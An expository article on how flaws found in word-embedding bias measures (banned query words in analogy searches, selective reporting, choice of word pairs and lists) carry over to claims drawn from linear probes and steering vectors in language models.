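# Lessons from word-embedding bias metrics for claims based on probes and steering vectors

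## How word vectors, probes and steering vectors are turned into claims

A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word. A program learns these numbers from the words that occur near that word in a large body of text. From 2016, researchers used word embeddings to measure social bias, for instance by checking whether the vector for "nurse" was closer to "woman" than to "man". Over the next five years, other researchers found that some of the results came from measurement choices rather than from the embeddings. These critics agreed that embeddings carry bias but disputed particular ways of showing it.

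Claims about large language models now often rest on a similar method. A researcher collects contrasting examples, such as true and false statements, extracts a direction from the numbers inside the model, scores new text along that direction, and reports that the model represents truth or holds some value. This kind of work has grown fast. The "linear representation hypothesis" is roughly the idea that neural networks represent concepts as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) found 11 new papers using that phrase in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

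### From neighbouring words to directions

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced word2vec. In its skip-gram version, a program moves through a text word by word and adjusts the current word's vector so that it better predicts the surrounding words. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) explains how the prediction is made. Each word has two vectors, one used when it is the current word and the other when it is a neighbour. The program multiplies the current word's vector and the neighbour's vector number by number and adds up the products to get their dot product. A higher dot product means a higher predicted probability that the neighbour appears. Comparing the current word with the whole vocabulary is slow, so a faster variant trains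 the vectors to distinguish real neighbours from words drawn at random.

GloVe, the other relevant embedding method, starts from a table of how often each pair of words occurs together and compresses it into vectors. Both methods give similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts, without anyone supplying definitions.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

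cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and it does not depend on their lengths. A single value means little alone, so researchers compare values, such as whether "nurse" has a higher cosine with "woman" than with "man".

Differences between vectors carry information too. Mikolov and colleagues reported that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector nearest to "queen". Their search skipped the words in the question, which later turned out to matter. "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" is nearest to "Paris". Subtracting "Spain" from "Madrid" seems to leave something like "capital of", which one can add to another country's vector.

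Why should subtraction do this? Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, start their explanation from the counts. Suppose each word has a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal and female, and each attribute multiplies the chance of meeting a given neighbour by its own factor, whatever the word's other attributes are. "King" and "queen" then differ only by the gender factor, and so do "man" and "woman". For every possible neighbour x:

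P(x | king) / P(x | queen) = P(x | man) / P(x | woman)

Now suppose that the dot product of two word vectors approximates the logarithm of how much more often the words occur together than chance would predict. Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so "king" minus "queen" and "man" minus "woman" have the same dot product with every word in the vocabulary. If those words are varied enough, the two differences must be the same vector. This vector represents gender, because subtracting "queen" from "king" removes the royalty they share.

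In real text the equality holds only roughly, but Korchinski and colleagues cite an earlier observation that analogies persist even after researchers delete the relevant word pairs, such as king with queen, from the co-occurrence data. The direction comes from the vocabulary as a whole. Accuracy depends on the test, and Lee and colleagues note that GloVe had a reported accuracy of 75% on one set of analogies but fell below 30% on a larger one.

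### The two findings that made bias metrics famous

*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) applied this arithmetic to a word2vec embedding of Google News articles, which holds 300 numbers for each of 3 million words and phrases. The result was "queen" for "man is to king as woman is to what?" and "homemaker" for "man is to computer programmer as woman is to what?"

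They also subtracted the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" and ranked occupations along the resulting direction. Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the female end, and maestro, skipper and protégé were at the male end. The ranking correlated at 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation was. It correlated at 0.81 with the ranking from a separate GloVe embedding, so the pattern was unlikely to be a quirk of one training run. They then used a program to generate 150 pairs of words whose difference ran roughly parallel to she minus he. At least half of the ten raters judged 29 of those pairs, about one in five, to be gender stereotypes, and at least half judged 72 to be appropriate, such as queen and king. This is a real finding, but it is less dramatic than the paper's title suggests.

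*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which is based on the Implicit Association Test from psychology. The Implicit Association Test measures how quickly people sort words. Most people sort faster when flowers are paired with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairing is reversed, and psychologists treat the difference in speed as a measure of association. WEAT replaces reaction time with cosine similarity between word vectors.

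*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an earlier draft, reports the results at length. GloVe vectors reproduced the preference for flowers over insects. They also placed European American names closer to pleasant words than African American names were, and female names closer to family than to career. For 50 occupations, the gender association of the word correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of workers in that occupation in the United States who were women. This last result is the hardest to dismiss because the employment figures came from labour statistics, which are independent of the embedding.

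The draft also contains an early example of a claim that goes beyond the score, because it describes an association between words as a hiring decision. In a field experiment, economists had sent out nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the applicant's name, and those with European American names had a 50% better chance of an interview. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues took names from that experiment and found that the European American ones were closer to pleasant words. They described these names as more likely "to be invited for interviews", and said openly that they were assuming closeness to pleasant words could stand in for an invitation.

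### Activations, probes and steering vectors

A word embedding is static, so "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about a river as in one about a loan. A modern language model computes a new vector for each word or word fragment at each of its layers, and these vectors, called activations, depend on the surrounding text. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, observes that static embeddings cannot meaningfully represent higher-level concepts such as truthfulness. For example, "the world is flat" is false, but the word "flat" alone is neither true nor false, so only a vector that reflects the whole sentence could represent its falsehood.

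A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from activations by a weighted sum:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The researcher runs labelled texts through the model, records h for each, fits w and b so that the scores match the labels, then tests the probe on new texts. The model itself does not change. The probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how the researcher words the labels. Lee and colleagues describe work by Nanda and others on a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for "black piece" and "white piece" reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%. A researcher who tried only the first pair of labels might have concluded that the model's activations did not encode the board linearly.

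A steering vector serves to change what the model writes. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built theirs from multiple-choice questions with two answers, one showing a behaviour and the other its opposite. They ran each question through the model twice, once ending in each answer letter, and recorded the activation at the letter. With N questions, the steering vector is the mean difference:

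v = (1/N) Σ [a(question, positive answer) − a(question, negative answer)]

The subtraction should cancel whatever the two versions of a question have in common. To steer the model, the researcher adds a multiple of v to the activation h at each position after the user's prompt, giving h + αv. A positive α should strengthen the behaviour and a negative one weaken it. One such vector was for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. When asked to agree that people should eat only dessert, Llama 2 called it a great idea with the vector added and explained why such a diet is unhealthy with the vector subtracted.

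### The common recipe

| Step | Embedding bias test | Linear probe | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick contrast examples | Word pairs or lists, such as she and he | Texts labelled true or false | Prompts ending in opposite answers |
| Extract a direction | Difference between word vectors | Weights w that fit the labels | Mean difference between activations |
| Score or intervene | Cosine of a new word with the direction | w · h + b for a new text | Add αv while the model writes |
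| Name the result | Gender bias | A representation of truth | A sycophancy vector |

The association test of Caliskan and colleagues fits the first column, although it isn't defined in terms of a direction. The test subtracts a word's average cosine with one list of words from its average cosine with another. If every vector is first scaled to length 1, the result equals the dot product of the word's vector with the difference between the two lists' average vectors.

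Several recent papers connect word vectors with probe and steering vectors. One of them, *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), cites evidence that large language models learn which pairs of words occur together before they learn more complicated patterns, and argues that these simple statistics continue to shape the models' activations. If so, a direction in a language model may still partly reflect word counts, as a direction in a word embedding does.

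The table also doesn't show a difference between steering vectors and probes. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that a steering vector and a word-vector difference are both displacements, or steps from one place in the space to another. A probe's weights specify how to compute a score from a position. Displacements and weights are stored as lists of the same length, so a cosine can be computed between them, but it depends on the units of each dimension. In a two-dimensional space, a displacement (1, 1) and probe weights (1, 1) have a cosine of 1. If the first dimension is measured in units a tenth the size, the displacement becomes (10, 1), and the weights must become (0.1, 1) for the probe to give the same scores. The cosine drops to about 0.2, although the model hasn't changed. A cosine between a probe and a steering vector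 is therefore meaningful only if there is a reason to trust the units.

### Four claims a direction may support

Suppose a probe for honesty classifies new texts with 95% accuracy. People may take that result to support any of four claims, each of which needs different evidence.

The most modest claim is that the information can be read out. By Lee and colleagues' definition, this holds for a given model, layer, property and set of texts if some w and b keep the average error below a chosen limit. If any of those changes, the claim has to be tested again. A probe can also do well by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, a control task in which each word gets a random label. If the probe learns the random labels just as well, it has revealed little about the model. Comparison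 with such a baseline is the main check on a readout claim. Researchers care about linear readout because they suppose that the next layer can easily pick up whatever a weighted sum can. *Use and usability* (2026) stresses that this is an assumption about whatever reads the information.

A stronger claim is that the model uses the information. Probe accuracy cannot show whether it does. Neuroscientists met this problem earlier: *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that researchers can decode the category of a seen object from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those parts predict how people categorise it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in a vision model that counts objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the activations at the objects' positions, but replacing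 those activations no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them flipped the answer, although probes recovered little of the count. Removing or adding the direction can at least partly test whether the model uses the information, and *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that combining readout and steering gives a stricter test than either alone.

The claim that the direction stands for this concept and no other faces an identifiability problem, meaning that many answers may fit the data equally well. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that many probes can reach the same accuracy while picking out different directions. The contrast examples may also differ in a second, unintended respect. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) mentions highly accurate probes that turned out to exploit the format of the task.

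*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general rival explanation, that directions named after correctness, safety or social bias may follow how probable the model already finds each answer. In experiments on a Gemma 3 model, a fixed steering vector built to favour correct answers instead favoured whichever answer, correct or wrong, the model had already found more probable. The vector affects the output, so it would pass a simple test of use, but its name would still be wrong. The experiments covered only question answering, so they don't show what directions do in freer kinds of writing. For question answering, researchers now have to rule out answer probability as an explanation, much as they had to rule out word frequency for embeddings. They can also test the name by using other contrast examples and by checking which answers the procedure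 could return.

The strongest claim is that the model holds the value. A person who values honesty tends to be honest across many situations, including ones where honesty puts them at a disadvantage, and a claim about a model's values should mean something similar. Steering is weak evidence for this claim because it can show that adding a vector makes the model flatter its users, but not how the model behaves without it. Braun also reports that steering vectors that work on average can have no effect on individual prompts, or the opposite of the intended effect. Association scores have a poor record of predicting behaviour even in people. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues cite a study in which implicit bias did not predict how cooperatively people behaved in a laboratory. To support a claim about values, researchers need to compare the measurement with the model's behaviour across varied situations,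 and repeat it often enough to show that the results are consistent. They also need to check that the direction represents the concept it is named after, since a consistent score for the wrong concept would not support the claim.

### What language models allow that embeddings did not

A static embedding is a table of numbers with no behaviour of its own, so any harm comes from a system that uses it. Bolukbasi and colleagues had to imagine such a system. In their example, a search engine uses the embedding to rank two student web pages that are identical except for the names John and Mary, and it puts John's higher for a query about computer science. A different search engine might have used the same vectors without that result. A language model answers questions and makes choices itself, so researchers can compare a score with what the model does.

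Researchers who study language models can also change an activation while the model is running. The later layers then compute from the altered activation, and any effect appears in the words that follow. Embedding researchers could edit vectors too, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did when they removed the gender component from words that should be neutral, but edited word vectors have no effect until another program uses them.

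## Checking which answers the test can return

"Man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker" became the best-known example of bias in a word embedding. The program that produced it could not have returned "computer programmer" as the answer, because the standard code for analogy queries never returns a word that is already in the query. In *Fair Is Better than Sensational: Man Is to Doctor as Woman Is to Doctor*, whose subtitle gives an answer that this rule forbids, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020) examined how far the famous answers depend on the rule and on other search settings.

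Tests other than analogies can have this problem too. If a claim about a model is false, we would usually expect an unremarkable output, such as "doctor", "no difference" or "neither". A test that cannot return that output may seem to support the claim whether or not it is true.

### Three formulas and the ban on query words

An analogy query has the form "a is to b as c is to what?", and the program searches the vocabulary for the best fourth word, d. Nissim and colleagues compared three formulas for "best". The oldest, 3CosAdd, comes from the original word2vec research:

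d = argmax [cos(d, c) − cos(d, a) + cos(d, b)]

Here "argmax" means the word d that makes the expression largest. For "man is to king as woman is to what?", a good answer has a vector close to those of "woman" and "king" and far from that of "man". If all vectors have length 1, the formula picks the word whose vector is closest to "king" minus "man" plus "woman".

One large term can dominate a sum, so Levy and Goldberg proposed multiplying and dividing the cosines instead. Their formula is 3CosMul, in which the 0.001 prevents division by zero:

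d = argmax [cos(d, c) × cos(d, b) / (cos(d, a) + 0.001)]

Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to generate whole pairs of words from a starting pair such as "she" and "he", without choosing b themselves. They scored every candidate pair as follows:

S(b, d) = cos(a − c, b − d) if |b − d| ≤ δ, and 0 otherwise

A pair scores highly if the difference between its two word vectors is parallel to the difference between the vectors for "she" and "he". The threshold δ excludes pairs of unrelated words. Bolukbasi and colleagues set it to 1, which for vectors of length 1 means the angle between the two word vectors can be at most 60 degrees.

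The ban on query words is in the code, not in any of these formulas. It is in word2vec, in the widely used library gensim, and in the program that Bolukbasi and colleagues released. The ban suits the original analogy test, where the four terms always differ, as in "Paris is to France as Tokyo is to Japan". But some good analogies repeat a term. The past tense of "split" is "split", and "cat" is to "animal" as "dog" is to "animal". "Man is to doctor as woman is to what?" may also need a repeated term, since "doctor" is arguably the unbiased answer. Several papers had mentioned the ban, but Nissim and colleagues believed that few people in the field knew of it, and even fewer outside it.

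They changed the code so that it could return any word, and ran three well-known queries on the Google News embedding.

| Query | 3CosAdd, query words banned | 3CosAdd, query words allowed | Bolukbasi formula, original settings | Bolukbasi formula, restrictions lifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man : doctor, woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor | midwife | gynecologist |
| he : doctor, she : ? | nurse | doctor | nurse | nurse |
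| man : computer programmer, woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer | no answer | schoolteacher |

3CosMul gave the same answers as 3CosAdd throughout. The formula of Bolukbasi and colleagues still returned "nurse" for "she" after the restrictions were removed, but this is not firmer evidence of bias, because the formula can hardly ever return "doctor" even when the surrounding code allows it. If b and d are the same word, the difference between their vectors is zero and has no direction, so the program scores the pair 0 and ranks it last.

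### A worked example with three dimensions

A small made-up embedding shows how the ban can create a stereotype. Suppose each word has three coordinates, for gender (positive is male), medicine and being a person.

| Word | Gender | Medicine | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 0.4 | 0 | 2 |
| woman | −0.4 | 0 | 2 |
| doctor | 0.1 | 3 | 1 |
| nurse | 0.1 | 2 | 1.5 |

The query "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" gives:

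doctor − man + woman = (−0.7, 3, 1)

This point has a cosine of 0.97 with "doctor" and 0.92 with "nurse", so the test returns "doctor" if query words are allowed as answers and "nurse" if "doctor" is banned. The second answer looks like clear evidence of sexism, but "doctor" and "nurse" have the same gender coordinate in this embedding, and "nurse" is slightly closer to "man" (cosine 0.60) than to "woman" (0.58).

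The program also returns "nurse" when the genders are swapped. The query "Woman is to doctor as man is to what?" gives the point (0.9, 3, 1), whose cosine is again 0.97 with "doctor" and 0.92 with "nurse". Because the program returns "nurse" for both sexes, an association between nursing and women cannot explain the answer. Anyone with a real embedding can run the swapped query in seconds.

Lifting the ban does not produce a good test of bias either. If we made "nurse" more female by increasing its gender coordinate in this embedding, its cosine with the landing point would rise and then fall but never exceed 0.95, so the query would always return "doctor". The unrestricted query would therefore return the unbiased answer even from a severely biased embedding.

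### Why nearby words win

Real embeddings behave similarly. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, used queries such as "debug is to debugging as scream is to what?". When he allowed every word as an answer, the program returned the word it was supposed to transform, here "scream", in 93% of cases, and the word in the position of "debugging" in another 5%. The vectors for "debug" and "debugging" are so similar that adding their difference to the vector for "scream" barely changes it. If "scream" is excluded, the nearest remaining word may well be "screaming", so the program could have found the right answer without the difference pointing in any particular direction.

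To find out how often this happens, Linzen tried procedures that ignore or reverse part of the question. One returned the nearest neighbour of the last word given. It got 70% of the plurals right, so in a question like "banana is to bananas as dog is to what?", the words "banana" and "bananas" contribute little. Another subtracted the difference where 3CosAdd adds it, and still got 45% right.

The arithmetic did help, since 3CosAdd beat these baselines in every category. In the embedding that Linzen examined most closely, its average accuracy was 0.60, compared with 0.24 for the nearest neighbour alone. But its advantage varied so much between categories that a single accuracy figure is a poor guide to whether a relation forms a consistent direction.

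Linzen also reversed the questions, so that a question asking for a city's state became one asking for a state's city. Both versions rely on the same difference between city and state, so a test of consistent directions should give similar results for each. Accuracy on these questions fell from 0.69 to 0.17 when they were reversed. This may be because a state has many cities, but each country in the test presumably has one capital, and accuracy for common capitals still fell from 0.90 to 0.53.

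Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, confirmed the pattern on a harder set of 98,000 questions covering 40 relations, with both GloVe and word2vec vectors. Accuracy fell as the distance between the words in a question and the correct answer grew. With GloVe, it was 0.59 for inflections such as "follow" and "follows", which tend to lie close together, but 0.08 for derived words such as "home" and "homeless". Against this trend, accuracy also dipped when the correct answer was extremely similar to a word in the question. They traced this dip to the ban on returning words from the question, which rules out the correct answer, "white", to "Snow is to white as sugar is to what?"

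These results change what we can conclude from the "doctor" answers that Nissim and colleagues obtained. Their earlier, longer draft, *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019), reports accuracy on the full Google analogy set. When query words were allowed as answers, accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.21 for 3CosAdd and from 0.75 to 0.47 for 3CosMul. The drop is almost the same when averaged over categories. Many of the errors were of the form "man is to king as woman is to king", although the search finds "queen" when query words are excluded. So a search that allows query words tends to return one even when the embedding holds a better answer. When such a search returns "doctor", this removes a piece of evidence for bias but doesn't show that the embedding is fair.

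A failed query is generally weak evidence that the vectors don't encode a relation. Rogers and colleagues cite earlier work in which a trained classifier found relations that 3CosAdd had missed in the same vectors.

### Settings that change the answer

Even with a fixed formula, the answer can depend on which words the researcher keeps in the vocabulary. Bolukbasi and colleagues started with the 50,000 most frequent entries in the Google News embedding and dropped any that contained capitals, digits or punctuation or had 20 or more characters, which left 26,377. "Gynecologist" ranks 51,839th by frequency and "computer programmer" 57,255th, so the frequency cutoff excluded both. The analogy in their paper's title came from 3CosAdd, and could not have come from their own pair-scoring formula with this vocabulary.

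Nissim and colleagues used the formula of Bolukbasi and colleagues to answer "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", varying the vocabulary and the threshold δ together.

| Threshold δ | 10,000 words | 50,000 words | 100,000 words | 500,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | doctors | doctors | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| 0.9 | nurse | nurse | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| 1.0 | nurse | midwife | gynecologist | gynecologist |
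| 1.1 | nurse | midwife | gynecologist | nurse midwife |
| 1.2 | woman | woman | gynecologist | nurse midwife |

With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, lowering δ from 0.9 to 0.8 changes the answer from "nurse" to "doctors". Researchers can't tune δ against correct answers, because nobody knows in advance what the right fourth word is. A researcher who reports only one cell of this table has made a choice, perhaps without noticing, that the reader can't see. Printing the whole table takes little effort and would show how the answer depends on that choice.

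"Gynecologist", the most stable answer, could reflect either the jobs that women do or the doctors that women visit. The ten best answers to the 3CosAdd query also include "obstetrician" and "midwife", and Nissim and colleagues point out that these professions have only women as patients. They also tried "man is to doctor as dog is to what?" and got "veterinarian", which is clearly the doctor that dogs visit. The query doesn't specify the relation between "man" and "doctor", so an answer can be accurate under one reading and look like a stereotype under another.

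Nissim and colleagues said that embeddings do encode human biases and that the field should deal with them, but they objected that analogies may have exaggerated some biases and hidden others. They praised Caliskan and colleagues for comparing embedding scores with the real share of women in each occupation. That comparison avoids the objection because it scores every occupation on a list. An occupation with no gender association can score near zero, whereas an analogy query must always return a word.

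### Probes and questions with only two answers

The usual probe for truth has a similar restriction, because it places every new statement on one side or the other of a boundary. For example, it must classify "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" as true or false, even though neither place exists and a language model therefore has no information about the claim.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested what happens to such statements. They collected true and false sentences about cities, medicines and word meanings, then added a third group with invented names. A program generated the names by recombining letter sequences from real ones, and the researchers used databases and web searches to remove any that existed. They ran 16 open models, each with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, on these sentences.

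They also let the two-way probes return "neither". They used conformal prediction on held-out true and false statements to work out which scores were typical of each label, so that the correct label would be among those that fitted at least 90% of the time. A statement that fitted neither label, or both, counted as "neither". If the probes had detected truth itself, they should have returned "neither" for the sentences about invented places. In Llama-3-8B, the probe confidently labelled most of them true or false. It also gave confident labels part-way through a sentence, at words such as "the", "city" and "of", before the sentence contained any claim.

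Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then trained probes with "neither" as a third label. They tested each probe on the two subjects it had not been trained on and scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing. A two-way probe built from the difference between average activations scored between 0.21 and 0.43, depending on the training subject. An ordinary three-way classifier that used the same position in the sentence scored between 0.61 and 0.77. A more elaborate three-way probe, which uses every position in the sentence, scored between 0.82 and 0.88.

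Part of this gap arises because the three-way probes saw examples of "neither" in training and the two-way probes did not, while the score rewards recognising all three categories. The three-way probes might also do well by detecting unfamiliar strings of letters, since every "neither" sentence contains made-up names. The paper acknowledges that these sentences are a stand-in for missing knowledge and need more validation. For future work, it suggests sentences about real events after a model's training cutoff, which would make a harder test. The two-way probes still fail, because their confident labels for non-existent cities are wrong whatever the third group represents.

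Later work by Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, keeps the third label and applies the three-way probe to 12 models with up to 72 billion parameters. They count a statement as a belief if "true" receives the highest of the three probabilities, and as suspended if "neither" does. For each belief P, they take other statements x that the model does not reject, run "Given x, P" through the model, and record how often the probability of "true" stays above a threshold. The threshold is the lowest probability of "true" among all the beliefs. Probability that moves to "neither" counts against the belief, so a statement can lose support without being classified as false.

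Dies and colleagues compared beliefs that had started with similar probabilities of "true". In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the beliefs that scored lower on this measure of stability shifted more when a user repeatedly challenged them in conversation. This supports the measure as a whole but does not isolate the benefit of the third label.

Researchers who question a model directly can lose the dull answer in the arithmetic. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) describes a common method, in which a prompt asks whether a statement is correct and offers A for correct and B for incorrect. If p(A) and p(B) are the model's probabilities for the two letters, the score is:

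score = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.03 and B a probability of 0.01, and spreads the remaining 0.96 over other replies, such as a request for more context. Its score is 0.75, the same as for a model that gives A 0.75 and B 0.25. The prompt in this method includes six worked examples, which probably push most of the probability onto the two letters, but readers cannot confirm that from the score alone. Reporting p(A) + p(B) next to the score would let them check.

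Questions about values need this check even more than questions of fact. If a researcher asks a model to choose between telling a painful truth and telling a kind lie, "it depends on who is asking" may be the most informative reply, but a score based on two answer letters discards it. Adding a third option helps only if the model selects it when appropriate. When Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad presented their statements as multiple-choice questions, the models tended to favour one label. Qwen-2.5-14B, for instance, chose "false" far too often. Researchers can test whether a procedure can return an unremarkable answer, such as "it depends", by including questions for which that answer is known to be correct.

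### Choosing which answers to report

Researchers may leave unremarkable answers out of a paper even when their procedure can return them. Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019) extended the work on gender bias to race and religion in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*. They trained five word2vec embeddings on the same text, about 56 million sentences by Reddit users in the United States. To guard against flukes, they used only the analogies that all five produced. They concluded from "viewing them directly" that bias was present, and printed six examples, which they described as a small subset.

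Nissim and colleagues traced how those examples came about over three versions of the paper. In the first version, Manzini and colleagues meant to ask "black is to criminal as Caucasian is to what?" but accidentally asked "Caucasian is to criminal as black is to what?" "Police" was among the top answers, and they printed the analogy with the groups swapped. The paper's title is therefore the opposite of what the embedding returned. Manzini and colleagues confirmed the mistake to Nissim and colleagues.

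A reversed query could still yield a striking example of the expected bias because the program returns a ranked list of words, and a person reading down the list can stop at any word that fits. The second version of the paper corrected the direction of the query, but in three of its six examples the printed word was not the top answer. The third version used new queries, and Nissim and colleagues could not reasonably reproduce four of its six examples, even when they looked through the ten best answers from each of the three formulas. In their closest attempt, "warzone", which the paper gives as an answer for "Muslim", ranked 7,172nd on average.

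These faults do not show that the Reddit embedding was unbiased. Manzini and colleagues also measured average cosine distances between words for social groups and words for stereotypes, and those figures do not depend on the six analogies. But people remembered the analogies. The president of the Association for Computational Linguistics showed some of them in the opening speech at its 2019 conference.

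Nissim and colleagues propose that anyone who reports the answer in position N should also print every answer ranked above it. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already gone further by listing all 150 generated pairs in an appendix with the crowd workers' ratings, not only the 29 that at least half the workers called stereotyped. Even this list contains no pairs of a word with itself, because the formula cannot produce them. The figure of 29 in 150 describes pairs of different words that lie along the gender direction, not the share of all occupations that carry a stereotype.

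Demonstrations of steering vectors are open to the same kind of selection. Suppose a vector has no reliable effect, but 2% of the outputs happen to look much more honest or flattering than usual. A researcher who generates 200 outputs will have about four good examples to print. Researchers can prevent this by choosing the prompts at random in advance and publishing every output beside its unsteered counterpart. Raters, whether people or programs, also need to be able to answer "no difference" and "neither makes sense". If they can only say which of two texts is more honest, they will pick one even when the vector has done nothing.

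## Choosing the contrast examples

A bias test built from contrasting examples measures only the difference between those examples. If a researcher defines the gender direction as "she" minus "he", the score for "surgeon" depends on everything that differs between the contexts of those two pronouns, not only on gender. Researchers have also used "mother" minus "father" and "Mary" minus "John" to represent gender, and each pair gives a somewhat different direction.

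### Ten word pairs for one concept

Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, measured how much this choice matters. They took the ten gendered pairs that Bolukbasi and colleagues had used to remove bias, including the three above, and scored 320 occupations in the Google News embedding with one pair at a time. For "she" and "he", the simplest score is:

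score(w) = cos(w, she) − cos(w, he)

A positive score puts the word on the female side. Only about a quarter of the occupations were on the same side with all ten pairs. Under a closely related formula, "surgeon" was male with "she" and "he" but female with "woman" and "man". Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.45 between the pairs. In 69% of cases, changing the pair shifted an occupation's score by more than one standard deviation of the scores of about 48,000 common words.

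The ten directions are similar by the usual standard, but two of them can still give different results for many words. Their average cosine with one another is 0.5, whereas the average for differences between randomly chosen words is 0.00, with a standard deviation of 0.09. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. If word vectors pointed evenly in every direction, two directions that far apart would give one in three words (60/180) associations of opposite sign. Words with weak associations are the most likely to switch. Zhang and colleagues found that pairs with more similar directions agreed more often about occupations.

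They also tried 58 words for traits, such as "assertive" and "compassionate", that people considered desirable in men or in women according to a 1974 psychological inventory. Using "mother" and "father" to define gender gave the best match with the expected genders, with a kappa of 0.45. "She" and "he" reached 0.35, and "woman" and "man", perhaps the most obvious choice, only 0.07.

The same paper offers a second explanation for the homemaker analogy, besides the ban on query words. Linzen had found that when two of the query words are similar, their vectors nearly cancel out and the search returns a neighbour of the third. In the Google News embedding, "man" and "woman" have a cosine of 0.77, and "homemaker" is fairly close to "computer programmer", with a cosine of 0.50. Zhang and colleagues also ran "man is to x as woman is to what?" on 550 word pairs with no gender relation, such as "apple"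 and "apples". For plurals, the query returned the second word of the pair 76% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the homemaker analogy is not due to gender bias, which goes further than the evidence. Similarity explains why the answer lies near "computer programmer", but not why "homemaker" ranked ahead of the other words near it. They suggest noise, because neither term is common. Gender may still have contributed, since Bolukbasi and colleagues found "homemaker" at the female end of their ranking of occupations. The swapped query, "woman is to computer programmer as man is to what?", would help to show whether it did.

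### Where published word lists come from

In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias and traced their origins as far as they could. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier bias research, seven extracted words from the text under study, six borrowed from psychology and other social sciences, and five used lists the researchers chose by hand. Some papers did more than one of these. Reusing earlier lists makes results comparable, but it also repeats the mistakes in those lists.

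Some word lists already include the association they are meant to test. One for domestic work includes "mom" and "mum", so any measurement that uses it will connect housework with women. One for ugliness includes "fat" and "wrinkled". A list of unpleasant words includes "cancer" and "jail", which may occur more often near some groups than others for reasons unrelated to dislike. Two lists of surnames meant to represent Black and white Americans both included "Harris" and "Robinson". Antoniak and Mimno ranked the whole vocabulary along the direction between these two lists. The gap between the lists' average ranks was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.91 for a pair of lists of female and male words, so the surname direction can hardly be measuring race.

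To show how this can affect a finding, they imagined a scholar who wants to know whether reviews of romance novels or reviews of history and biography portray women more negatively. They trained embeddings on each kind of review and measured how close six published lists of female words were to unpleasant words. The lists gave similar results for the romance reviews but widely varying results for the history and biography reviews, so there was a large difference between the genres with some lists and no clear difference with others. One of the six lists consists of words for roles that people associate with women, such as "nanny", "librarians" and "socialite", rather than words for women.

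How researchers pair the words also matters. Bolukbasi and colleagues combined their ten pairs by finding the single line that best accounts for the differences within pairs. With "man" matched to "woman" and "he" to "she", one line accounts for far more of the variation than any other. When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the partners, that dominant line disappeared. But when they shuffled pairs for social class, such as "richest" and "poorest", the best line accounted for more of the variation than it had with the correct partners. A large share of explained variation therefore doesn't prove that the pairs define the intended concept.

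### How much of the variation is random

Training an embedding starts from random numbers, which could cause some of the instability, but this is a minor problem unless the words are rare. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, trained 32 embeddings that differed only in the random seed, and repeated this for three bodies of text and two embedding methods. Most words got similar gender scores each time, with an intraclass correlation above 0.6 (1 would be perfect agreement). In word2vec embeddings of Wikipedia text, reliability fell below 0.5 for about one in 10,000 frequent words and one in 1,000 words of the full vocabulary.

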